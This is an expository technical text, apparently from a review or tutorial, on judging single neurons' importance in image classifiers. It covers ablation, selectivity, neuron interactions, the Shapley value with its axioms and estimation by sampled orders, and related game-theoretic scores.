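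This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose two neurons in the first layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two neurons in the second layer have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective neuron lowers accuracy more, but across all four neurons, removing the more selective ones tends to lower it less.

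The paradox probably explains only part of the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues also examined each layer separately, and still found no relationship in the later layers. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that used it. The two groups also removed neurons differently. Amjad and colleagues removed them cumulatively because removing one neuron from a network with many spare ones often has a negligible effect, whatever the neuron does.

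### Changing selectivity during training

Removals can't settle whether a network had to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity itself in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They added a term to the loss that the network minimises in training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where μ<sub>SI</sub> is the selectivity index averaged over the units of each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it.

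In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the selectivity term. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, removing about 95% of the selectivity lowered accuracy by around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity in the ResNet-18 lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at the strongest.

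A network could reduce the penalty but keep its selectivity by spreading a class signal over several units, so that a weighted sum of their outputs remained selective although no single unit was. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sums they could find. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity barely changed. Most of the selectivity had therefore disappeared, though some may have survived in combinations of units near the output.

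Image classifiers evidently don't need highly selective single units to perform well. But an ordinary AlexNet, trained without the penalty, may depend on its bed unit even if another AlexNet could learn to recognise bedrooms without one. The role of selective neurons may also change during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing them does more damage in the first passes through the training data than later.

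Experiments on newer models give mixed evidence, mostly outside ordinary image classification. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three models that answer questions about images, covering 25 cultural groups. Removing neurons that responded to one culture mainly damaged answers about that culture, while removing random neurons changed little. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), removing an audio model's class-specific neurons hurt recognition of their classes more than removing random neurons did. As in the older image classifiers, it also improved recognition of some other classes, such as country and pop in a music dataset.

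*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons in a vision model that responded selectively to speckle, a grainy noise common in radar images. Restoring only these neurons did not improve the model's reconstruction of the image. Because the study restored neurons instead of removing them, and looked at a type of noise instead of a class, it is only indirect evidence in the dispute over class-selective units.

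### Retraining after removal

Meyes and colleagues examined how far a damaged network can recover. They removed filters from the two layers of VGG-19 where removals did the most harm, and froze the earlier layers so that the later ones had to adapt. A single pass of retraining almost made up for the loss of a quarter of a layer's filters. The immediate damage varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters they removed, but the network recovered about equally well in each case. So filters whose removal did more damage were not necessarily harder to replace.

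They then alternated between removing filters and retraining until they had removed about 80% of the filters in the layer. Top-five accuracy ended less than 4 percentage points below the original. The remaining filters could support most of the classifier's performance, but only after retraining on 1.2 million labelled images had changed how the later layers used them.

Retraining may not fully restore accuracy after individual weights, rather than whole filters, are removed. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* removed the largest 10% of the weights in several image classifiers, and accuracy stayed 10–20% below the original despite retraining. Nearly all the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band of weights around the largest 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from the loss of the other large weights. Still, a weight's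 size alone was a poor predictor of how much removing that weight would reduce accuracy. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the tenth whose removal reduced accuracy most, compared with the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

### Backups and pairs

Removing neurons one at a time fails most clearly when neurons can compensate for each other's loss. In the digit classifier, Meyes and colleagues found pairs of units whose joint removal did more harm than the two single removals combined. Joint removal could also help more than the single removals combined. Removing units 5 and 10 together improved recall for fives by 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 and 0.5 points for the single removals.

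For two neurons, the part of the joint effect that single removals do not account for is

$$I_{12} = \Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

where Δ<sub>12</sub> is the drop in V after removing both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of backups in transformers, uses this quantity and extends it to larger sets. It can be positive or negative, as two of the examples that Amjad and colleagues discuss make clear. In one, two neurons always have the same output. In the other, each neuron is either on or off, and the image belongs to class A if exactly one of them is on and to class B otherwise. The table assumes a classifier with two equally common classes that relies entirely on the pair. It also assumes that the later layers need only one of the two identical neurons.

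| | Intact accuracy | After removing one | After removing both | *I*<sub>12</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical neurons | 100% | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| Class depends on the combination | 100% | 50% | 50% | −50 points |

The identical neurons respond clearly to the class, but their leave-one-out effects are zero. When the class depends on the combination of two neurons, neither neuron's response alone is informative about the class, so both have zero selectivity, yet removing either one reduces the classifier to guessing. Recording responses can therefore identify neurons that single removals miss, and vice versa.

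Removing single neurons can miss the importance of larger groups in the same way. In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, which has 500 neurons, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring neurons before the network lost its ability to classify. Yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance. Because the layer has more of these neurons than it needs, removing any one of them is unlikely to do much harm.

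Two neurons can have a positive *I*<sub>12</sub> without carrying the same information. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points in the class scores, and two unrelated filters, one for stripes and one for grass, each contribute 2 points to that lead. Removing either filter leaves the prediction correct, but removing both makes it wrong, because accuracy depends only on whether the correct class still leads. Using the class score as V would remove this effect, since the two losses would add up.

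Damage can also compound simply because the disturbance is large. Kousar and Zia removed whole blocks from recent ImageNet classifiers. In the three versions of MambaVision, removing one block lowered accuracy by only 0.11 to 0.34 points on average, but removing all the blocks of one type lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the individual drops. Shuffled disturbances of the same size compounded much less, so most of the excess depended on what those blocks computed. But for pairs of neighbouring blocks, shuffled disturbances reproduced most of the excess when their directions were as similar to each other as those of the real removals. A block contains many neurons, so these figures may not carry over to pairs of filters, but the same shuffling control would be useful there.

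The hardest case for single removals is a dormant backup, a neuron that affects the output only after another has failed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that, in the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and leave-one-out effect as an irrelevant neuron. To tell them apart, the experimenter must first remove the neurons that the backup covers for, then measure the backup's effect again. Greedy removal does this from its second step onwards, but only for backups of the neurons it has already removed.

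Testing every pair of neurons would find such backups when each stands in for a single neuron, but would miss a backup for two neurons. Inception-v3 has about 148 million pairs of filters, and testing them all at two minutes each would take more than 560 years. The Shapley value instead averages a neuron's effect over coalitions of every size, including those that lack its backups.

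## The Shapley value of a neuron

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's achievement among its members. Fakhar and Hilgetag illustrate the problem with people who share an office and its energy bill. The person who uses the most energy should pay the most, and someone who uses none should pay nothing, so equal shares would be simple but unfair. In a neural network, the members are neurons and the achievement to divide is the network's performance.

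Game theorists call this kind of problem a cooperative game. It consists of a set of players and a number for every coalition they could form. Here the players are the *n* neurons in *N*, and the number for a coalition *S* is *V(S)*, the performance with only those neurons working. *V(∅)* is the performance with every neuron removed. The marginal contribution of neuron *i* to a coalition *S* is *V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)*. The leave-one-out effect is a neuron's marginal contribution to the coalition of all the other neurons.

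### Averaging over orders and coalitions

Imagine starting with all the neurons removed and switching them on one at a time in some order π. When neuron *i* comes on, performance changes by its marginal contribution to the neurons already working, $P_i^\pi$. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all *n*! possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[V\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big) - V\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

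Many orders lead to the same coalition. The members of *S* can come before *i* in |*S*|! different orders, and the remaining neurons can follow it in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders. Grouping the orders in this way gives the subset form of the same formula:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\Big]$$

Neuron *i* is equally likely to take any of the *n* places in a random order. Each coalition size from 0 to *n* − 1 therefore has a total weight of 1/*n*, split equally among the coalitions of that size. The leave-one-out effect has a weight of only 1/*n*.

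The zebra classifier from the greedy removal example shows the difference this makes. Greedy removal missed its two interchangeable stripe filters because removing either one alone lowered recall by only one point. To calculate the Shapley values, suppose also that recall is 70% with only one stripe filter working, 12% with only the hoof filter, 6% with only the grass filter and 0% with none of them. The next table shows how many points of recall each filter adds on average to coalitions of each size.

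| Filter | No others working | One other | Two others | All three others (leave-one-out effect) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each stripe filter | 70 | 48 | 24.3 | 1 | 35.8 |
| Hooves | 12 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Grass | 6 | 8 | 7.3 | 6 | 6.8 |

A stripe filter adds about 70 points to recall when the other stripe filter is missing and at most 2 when the other is working. Each situation occurs in half of all orders, so the average is about 36. The stripe filters now rank first instead of last, and removing the two highest-ranked filters lowers recall from 90% to 20%. In other networks, the highest-ranked neurons need not be the set whose removal does the most damage.

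### The four axioms

Other averages would also have lifted the stripe filters to the top. The usual argument for this one is that it alone satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Null player: a neuron that changes no coalition's performance has a value of zero.
- Symmetry: two neurons have equal values if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Additivity: if *V* is the sum of two measures, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for those two measures.
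- Efficiency: the values of all the neurons add up to *V(N) − V(∅)*.

Efficiency follows from the ordering form. In any single order, the changes add up to *V(N)* − *V(∅)*, so their averages over all orders do too.

Ghorbani and Zou write that the values add up to *V(N)*, which is correct only if *V(∅)* is zero. If every filter is fixed at its mean, the image can't affect the output, so the network gives every image the same answer. With 1,000 equally common classes, *V(∅)* is then 0.1%, which is negligible. But their face classifier has only two classes, which make up about 60% and 40% of the test images. Its accuracy with no filters working would be about 60% or 40%, so the values should add up to roughly 38 or 58 points, not 98. If *V* is instead the recall for one class, *V(∅)* is 100% for the class the network always predicts and 0% for the others. For the class it always predicts, the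 values add up to a negative number unless the intact network's recall is perfect.

Ghorbani and Zou argue for additivity on practical grounds. Several hospitals that use the same model may be unable to share their patients' data, but each can compute the neurons' values on its own data, and they can then add the results. Additivity also means that, when all classes have the same number of images, a neuron's value for overall accuracy is the average of its values for the class recalls.

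Leave-one-out effects also satisfy the null player, symmetry and additivity axioms, and violate only efficiency. In the zebra example, they add up to 18 points, although the four filters together account for 90.

The proof that no other formula satisfies all four axioms starts with a simple game in which the axioms determine every neuron's share. Take a group of neurons *R*, and let performance be *c* if all of them work and zero otherwise. Neurons outside *R* are null players, so they get nothing. The members of *R* are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by efficiency each share must be *c*/|*R*|.

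Any performance measure is a sum of such simple games, one for each group *R*, plus the constant *V(∅)*. The amount that belongs to *R* is

$$c_R = \sum_{T\subseteq R}(-1)^{|R|-|T|}\,V(T)$$

For a pair of neurons, this is *V({1,2}) − V({1}) − V({2}) + V(∅)*, or what the two achieve together beyond the sum of what each achieves alone. By additivity, a neuron's value for *V* must be the sum of its shares in all these games:

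$$\phi_i = \sum_{R\,\ni\, i}\frac{c_R}{|R|}$$

This is another form of the Shapley value. It shows that the value splits every joint effect equally among the neurons that produce it.

The axioms don't determine which units should count as players. Ghorbani and Zou include the filters of all layers in one game, because a separate game for each layer would ignore interactions between filters in different layers. Separate games also make values from different layers hard to compare. In a network like VGG-16, where every signal passes through every layer, removing a whole layer makes the network give the same answer for every image. If the classes are of equal size, the values in each layer's game therefore add up to the same total, so filters in a layer of 64 have on average eight times the value of filters in a layer of 512.

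### A network that computes a maximum

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, constructed a network small enough to work through by hand. Their purpose was pruning, which means permanently removing units to make a network smaller and faster. The network outputs the larger of two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 10. It has four hidden units, and computes

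$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\underbrace{\tfrac12\max(0,x_2-x_1)}_{A}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\max(0,x_1-x_2)}_{B}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\max(0,x_1+x_2)}_{C}+\underbrace{0}_{D}$$

Unit C supplies the average of the two numbers. Either A or B, depending on which number is larger, adds half the gap between the two numbers. The network multiplies D's output by zero, so D has no effect.

Performance here is the average squared error, so a unit's marginal contribution is how much adding it reduces that error. For two independent numbers of this kind, the average of the squared maximum is 50, the average of $(x_1-x_2)^2$ is 50/3, and the average of $(x_1+x_2)^2$ is 350/3. These three averages determine the error of every coalition.

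| Units working, apart from D | What the output still lacks | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole maximum | 50 |
| A or B alone | Half of the sum on half of the inputs, the whole maximum on the rest | 39.58 |
| A and B | Half of the sum | 29.17 |
| C alone | Half of the gap | 4.17 |
| C with A or B | Half of the gap, on half of the inputs | 2.08 |
| A, B and C | Nothing | 0 |

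When C is missing, switching on A lowers the error by 10.42, whether or not B is working. When C is working, switching on A lowers the error by 2.08. C comes before A in half of all orders, so A's Shapley value is (10.42 + 2.08)/2 = 6.25, and B's is the same. C lowers the error by 45.83 if it comes before both A and B, by 37.5 if it comes between them and by 29.17 if it comes after both. These three cases are equally likely, so C's Shapley value is the average of the three reductions, 37.5.

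| Unit | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| B | 2.08 | 6.25 |
| C | 29.17 | 37.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33.33 | 50 |

The Shapley values add up to 50, the total that Ancona and colleagues report, while removing neurons one at a time accounts for only two-thirds of it. The remaining third comes from squaring the error. The same correction lowers the squared error more when the error is large, so A and C are each worth more when the other is missing.

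Ancona and colleagues require a good score to be zero for D, equal and non-zero for A and B, and higher for C than for either of them. Scores based on the size of a unit's weights, or on how often its output is above zero, were non-zero for D because they ignore what happens to the output afterwards. Gradient-based scores were zero for units that the network needs. This happened because the intact network makes no errors and the squared error is flat at its minimum, so a tiny change in any unit has no measurable effect.

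Of the scores in the comparison, only the Shapley value met all the requirements. Leave-one-out effects were not included, but they also meet the requirements and rank the units in the same order. The example is therefore a good argument for removing units instead of relying on weights or gradients, but it doesn't show that averaging over coalitions ranks units better than removing them one at a time.

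### Backups, indispensable parts and values of zero

The Shapley value loses information even in a network with two neurons. Suppose *V* is 1 when the network works and 0 when it fails. One network might need only one of its neurons, whichever it is, while another needs both. Ghorbani and Zou mention a third possibility, in which the network performs well with both neurons or neither but badly with only one, as when two neurons cancel each other out.

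| Network | *V* with neither | *V* with one | *V* with both | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| Both or neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |

In a two-neuron network where either neuron is enough for a score of 1, the neuron added first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. If both neurons are needed, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Averaged over both orders, each neuron's Shapley value is one half in either network, so the Shapley value can't distinguish a backup from an indispensable neuron. Leave-one-out effects can, because removing one neuron lowers the score by 1 when both are needed and by 0 when either is enough, although an effect of 0 makes the backups look useless.

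A neuron's Shapley value shrinks as more neurons can do the same job. If any one of ten identical neurons is enough to add 1 to the network's score, each has a value of 0.1, so a neuron that always adds 0.2 ranks above all of them. A low value may therefore mean that a neuron does little, or that it shares an important job with many others.

In the third network, whichever neuron is added first lowers performance by 1 and the other then raises it by 1, so both have a value of zero. Yet removing either one from the intact network makes it fail. Ghorbani and Zou give this case as an example of the interactions that their formula includes, but the interactions cancel out in the result. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper noted more generally that although a neuron that does nothing always has a value of zero, a neuron with a value of zero may still have a significant role.

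Effects can also cancel across images. By additivity, a unit's value for the average loss is the average of its values for the individual images. Ancona and colleagues found units with large positive values on some images and large negative values on others. If a unit's value is +0.3 on half the images and −0.3 on the other half, its average is zero, and a method that prunes by average value would remove it even though it contributes to the network's performance on half the images. Ancona and colleagues therefore ranked units by the mean of their values plus twice the standard deviation, which gives this unit a score of 0.6. They report that this works much better for pruning, but the scores no longer add up to the network's performance.

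Negative values carry information when they are consistent. Ancona and colleagues took untrained, fully connected networks with random weights, which classified at about chance level (10%). They removed every unit with a negative average value and left the other weights unchanged. The best of five random starts then reached 50.0% accuracy on handwritten digits and 23.3% on CIFAR-10, so a typical network probably gained less.

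The last column of the table shows that a measure of pairs can separate all three networks. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, define the interaction between neurons *i* and *j* as

$$I_{ij} = \phi_{(ij)} - \phi_{i,\bar{\jmath}} - \phi_{j,\bar{\imath}}$$

where $\phi_{(ij)}$ is the Shapley value of the pair when it counts as a single player, and the other two terms are each neuron's value in a network from which the other is missing. The result is negative if the two neurons overlap and positive if they need each other. These signs are the reverse of those for $I_{12}$ in the discussion of backups and pairs, because that quantity counts the losses from removal, while this one counts the gains from adding neurons. In the maximum network, the interaction is −8.33 between A and C. It is 0 between A and B,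 which never respond to the same input.

Ghorbani and Zou describe their method as one of the few that take interactions into account. Another reviewer replied that game theory already had several, such as the Banzhaf interaction index. Such indices describe the interactions separately, whereas the Shapley value includes them in one number per neuron. The indices are more informative, but they produce a much longer list of results, with one number for every pair of neurons, and can miss interactions that need three or more neurons.

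### Objections to averaging over coalitions

The axioms determine a unique way to divide *V*, but they don't establish that *V* is a useful quantity to divide. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) note in *Seeing Through Distractions* that a growing literature criticises Shapley-based explanations because the scores depend on the choice of *V* and on the values that replace the missing parts. For example, setting removed filters to zero and fixing them at their mean define two different games, and the Shapley values of both satisfy every axiom.

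Removing even a single filter can give later layers inputs unlike any in training, but the Shapley value is more exposed to this problem because it also uses coalitions in which most of the network is missing. In practice, using accuracy as the measure limits the harm. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random destroys its performance. In smaller coalitions, adding one more filter hardly ever improves accuracy, so nearly all of a filter's value comes from coalitions that contain at least about 90% of the network. If *V* is the loss or a class score, adding a filter to a broken network can still change *V* a lot, which may distort the average.

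A related objection is that experimenters often care about coalitions of one particular size. *Shapley Pruning* (2024) argues that someone who wants to compress a network to *K* units should look at subsets of size *K* instead of averaging over all sizes. This seems right for compression. Similarly, someone who wants to know what the intact network relies on has little reason to care how a neuron behaves in a nearly empty one. The defence of the Shapley value is that weighting all sizes equally makes the shares add up. That matters for dividing credit among neurons, but not for forecasting the damage from removing certain neurons.

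Nagarajan and colleagues, who study regions of an image instead of neurons, describe how an average can be misleading. In one of their experiments, every training picture of a dog has a red marker, and so do some pictures of cats. The marker can then become a "contextual distractor" for cats, which is a feature that lowers the class score when it is added to the complete picture, although it may raise the score when little of the picture is visible. The same could happen with a neuron. Suppose a filter adds 6 points of recall on average to small coalitions and 2 points to medium ones, but subtracts 2 points from large ones. If the three ranges are equally wide, its Shapley value is +2, but the intact network would probably do better without it.

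Smaller coalitions should still count because, as Nagarajan and colleagues point out, a feature may support a class when few other features are present and stop helping once others are added. In the zebra example, each stripe filter's contribution is visible only in coalitions that lack the other.

### The Banzhaf value and the least core

The choice of coalition sizes can be written into the formula. If $M_i(k)$ is the average marginal contribution of neuron *i* to coalitions of *k* other neurons, then a whole family of scores, called semivalues, has the form

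$$\phi_i^w = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k\,M_i(k), \qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The Shapley value sets every weight to 1/*n*, and the leave-one-out effect puts all the weight on *k* = *n* − 1. The Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight, so $w_k = \binom{n-1}{k}/2^{n-1}$. In the zebra example, this gives 36 to each stripe filter, 11.75 to hooves and 7.25 to grass. The ranking is unchanged, but the values add up to 91 points, while the recall is 90. With two neurons, the Banzhaf and Shapley values are identical, so the Banzhaf value doesn't distinguish a backup from an indispensable part either.

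The Banzhaf value has a more serious problem for a large classifier. Most subsets of a large set contain about half of its members, so with 17,216 filters, practically all coalitions contain between 8,300 and 8,900. Inception-v3 fails long before it has lost half its filters, so if *V* is accuracy, nearly every filter's Banzhaf value would be close to zero. A weighted version, in which each of the other filters works with a probability of, say, 99%, would avoid this, but the experimenter would have to justify the probability.

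The least core replaces averaging with a set of limits. It looks for shares $x_i$ that add up to the total and give every coalition at least what it could achieve alone, minus an allowance ε that is as small as possible. With performance counted from *V(∅)*, so that *v(S) = V(S) − V(∅)*, the conditions are

$$\sum_{i\in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i\in S} x_i \ge v(S)-\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } S\subseteq N$$

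The neurons other than *i* must together receive at least *v(N∖{i})* − ε, so neuron *i* can receive at most its leave-one-out effect plus ε. This limits the credit of a neuron that harms the intact network, even if it is useful in smaller coalitions. In experiments on image classifiers, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the Shapley value and other methods often gave distractors more credit than the least core did.

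But the least core may not give a single answer. If a network needs both of two neurons, ε is zero and any split satisfies the conditions, even one that gives all the credit to one neuron. If either neuron is enough, ε is one half and only an equal split works. The size of ε therefore distinguishes the two networks, but the shares may not, because an equal split is allowed in both. The number of conditions also doubles with every additional neuron, and Nagarajan and colleagues cite evidence that checking only a sample of coalitions makes harmful features harder to identify.

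### From lesion experiments to pruning

Neuroscientists used the Shapley value to interpret lesions long before Ghorbani and Zou applied it to image classifiers. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes each element's contribution from experiments that disable several elements at once. The paper applies the method to a model of the lamprey's swimming circuit and to data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

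Kaufman and colleagues extended the method to genes and to living neurons. Removing a single gene often changes little because a duplicate or another pathway takes over, so they argued for disabling several elements at once. For neurons, they reanalysed experiments in which a laser had destroyed sensory cells that the worm *C. elegans* uses to move towards chemicals such as serotonin. Eight pairs of cells can form 256 coalitions, but the original researchers had tested only 31. Kaufman and colleagues fitted a regression model to predict the rest. The model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in held-out results, depending on the chemical.

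One pair of cells, ASE, had the largest value for all four chemicals analyzed. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, so on average the worms would have found the chemicals more reliably without it. This agrees with other experiments, in which ASH helped the worm avoid toxic substances. For three of the four chemicals, the interaction between the two pairs was negative, meaning that each contributed less when the other was intact.

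An experimenter can run any coalition in an artificial network, so there is no need for a regression model to estimate missing results, though computing time limits how many coalitions can be run. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants of the method for larger systems and applied them to networks of up to 100 neural elements that control simulated agents searching for food. Fakhar and Hilgetag later used the method on every neuron and every connection of an artificial network.

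Pruning researchers also used Shapley values, but to find the neurons that matter least. A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's paper pointed out that it did not cite Florin Leon's 2014 paper, which had already ranked neurons by Shapley value for pruning. Stier and three co-authors (2018) also treated neurons as players and removed those with low values. They reported that the Shapley value measured contributions better than other heuristics.

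Ancona and colleagues tested their Shapley-based ranking on VGG-16. They removed the filters of one layer at a time, lowest-ranked first, and averaged the rise in test loss over all the removals. On CIFAR-10, the average rise was 0.31 with their ranking, compared with 0.47 for the best of the weight- and gradient-based scores and 0.48 for a random order. The advantage shrank as they retrained the pruned networks on more data. This agrees with an earlier finding by Deepak Mittal and colleagues that, with enough data and retraining, a network recovers equally well whichever ranking is used to choose the filters to remove.

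Computing exact Shapley values for *n* units requires measuring the performance of all 2<sup>*n*</sup> coalitions, which Ancona and colleagues consider infeasible for more than 15 to 20 units. For the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, the number of coalitions has 5,183 digits, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values from a sample of orders.

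## Estimating Shapley values in a network with thousands of filters

The Shapley value is an average over all possible orders, so a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate. Ghorbani and Zou add two shortcuts to this standard method. They abandon an order once the network has failed, and they stop measuring filters that clearly belong inside or outside the top 100.

### Recording drops along a random order

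The experimenter starts with the intact network, removes the filters one at a time in a random order, and records how much V drops at each removal. Each drop is the removed filter's marginal contribution to the coalition that remains. Removing filters gives the same average as adding them, because every order is as likely as its reverse. The table shows two orders for the zebra classifier from the earlier examples.

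| Removal | First order | Recall left | Drop | Second order | Recall left | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hooves | 80% | 10 | Stripe filter 1 | 89% | 1 |
| 2 | Stripe filter 1 | 78% | 2 | Stripe filter 2 | 20% | 69 |
| 3 | Grass | 70% | 8 | Grass | 12% | 8 |
| 4 | Stripe filter 2 | 0% | 70 | Hooves | 0% | 12 |

One pass through an order gives one sample for every filter and takes *n* + 1 evaluations of V. The drops in each order add up to 90 points, so the estimates satisfy the efficiency axiom even after one pass.

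Estimating each filter's value takes many more orders. A stripe filter's drop is either at most 2 points or about 70, which gives a standard deviation of 34 points. After *m* orders, the standard error of the average is 34/√*m*, or 3.4 points after 100 orders. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take almost 120,000 orders. Filters with backups, which are the main reason to average over coalitions, are also among the hardest to estimate.

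### Stopping once the network has failed

Removing every filter in one order takes 17,217 evaluations in Inception-v3, most of them on networks that no longer work. Ghorbani and Zou therefore stop when V falls below a set threshold, record a drop of zero for the remaining filters, and draw a new order. Most orders in Inception-v3 ended before 1,500 removals, which cut the number of evaluations by more than a factor of ten.

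The paper gives two values for this threshold for Inception-v3, 20% accuracy in the list of settings and 10% in the discussion of early stopping. The recorded drops in an order add up to the intact network's accuracy, about 74%, minus the accuracy left at the stop. Up to 20 of those 74 points are therefore never credited to any filter if the threshold is 20%, and up to 10 if it is 10%. This probably changes the ranking little, but the values no longer add up to the total.

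They set the accuracy threshold at 60% for SqueezeNet, which they trained to predict gender from faces. A failed network can still be right about 60% of the time on this two-class task, so its accuracy might never fall below a lower threshold.

Early stopping also reveals which coalitions the estimates describe. If each order stops after *T* removals, the method estimates

$$\tilde\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=n-T}^{n-1} M_i(k)$$

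where $M_i(k)$ is again the average marginal contribution of filter *i* to coalitions of *k* others. With *T* = 1,500 and *n* = 17,216, only coalitions with at least 91% of the filters count. A filter comes among the first 1,500 in about 9% of orders, so 3,000 orders give it some 260 informative samples and about 2,740 automatic zeros. Its score is roughly 0.087 times its average drop in a network that has lost up to 1,500 other filters at random. If removing it from such a network costs 5 points on average, its score is about 0.44 points.

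This wastes no evaluations, since each one still measures a real drop, but it leaves very little data about backups. If either of two filters can do the same job, removing one causes a drop only in orders where the other has already been removed and the network still works. Both must then be among the first 1,500 filters removed, with the other one first, which happens in about 0.4% of orders, or 11 of 3,000. If any one of three filters can do the job, the expected number of such orders for each is below one. A sample of 3,000 orders can therefore detect pairs of backups if the damage is large, but it will usually miss larger groups. More orders would help only partly, because the Shapley value of such filters is small when V is accuracy and the network fails so early.

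### Sampling only the filters near the cutoff

The second shortcut comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown average payouts. The gambler wants to find the best machines without wasting plays on poor ones. Here each filter is a machine, and each recorded drop is a payout.

Ghorbani and Zou keep a confidence interval around each filter's average drop and compare the interval with the *k*-th largest average, which is the cutoff for the top *k*. They set *k* to 100. A filter is in the top *k* if its whole interval lies above the cutoff and out if the whole interval lies below. Only filters whose interval contains the cutoff need more samples. The next table shows one round with *k* = 2 and invented values in percentage points. The cutoff is the second-largest average, 1.6.

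| Filter | Average drop | Interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.2 to 3.8 | In the top two |
| B | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.2 | Keep sampling |
| C | 1.3 | 0.6 to 2.0 | Keep sampling |
| D | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.9 | Not in the top two |

The following procedure uses both shortcuts. A filter counts as undecided if its interval extends past the cutoff by at least the tolerance ε on both sides.

```
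mark every filter as undecided
while any filter is undecided:
    restore all filters
    draw a random order and a random batch of images
    measure V for the intact network
    for each filter in the order:
        if the last measured V is below the threshold:
            record a drop of 0 for each undecided filter still to come
            end this order
        if the filter is undecided:
            measure V, unless the previous step has just done so
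            remove the filter
            measure V again and record the drop
        otherwise:
            remove the filter without measuring
    update the averages and intervals
    cutoff = the k-th largest average
    undecided = filters with
        lower limit + ε < cutoff < upper limit − ε
return the k filters with the largest averages
```

The line that measures V before removing an undecided filter fills a gap in the algorithm printed in Ghorbani and Zou's paper, which a reviewer called ill-defined because it uses performance values before setting them. If most filters are already decided, the undecided ones are scattered through the order, so each needs two evaluations instead of one. Cutting the number of samples to a tenth may therefore cut the number of evaluations only to a fifth.

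### The width of the confidence intervals

To set the intervals, Ghorbani and Zou use the empirical Bernstein bound. For filter *i* with $t_i$ recorded drops, it limits the error of the average by

$$\big|\phi_i-\hat\phi_i\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\sigma_i^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t_i}}+\frac{7R\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3\,(t_i-1)}$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the average drop, $\hat\sigma_i^2$ is the sample variance of the drops, δ is the permitted probability of failure and *R* is the range of values that a drop can take. The first term shrinks if the drops vary little. The second term protects against rare, large drops that have not occurred yet. A filter that costs 20 points in 1% of orders and nothing in the rest has an average drop of 0.2 points, but there is a 37% chance that 100 orders will include none of the large drops. The sample variance would then be zero, and only the second term would keep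 the filter under consideration.

They set *R* = 1, ε = 0.0001 (0.01 percentage points) and, in their list of settings, δ = 0.1. Their main text gives δ = 0.05 for the comparison on SqueezeNet, which would make the second term 23% larger. The table shows the bound for δ = 0.1 and a filter whose drops have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The last column gives an ordinary 90% interval based on the normal distribution. Widths are in percentage points to either side of the average.

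| Samples | First term | Second term | Bernstein bound | Normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.045 | 0.233 | 0.278 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.070 | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

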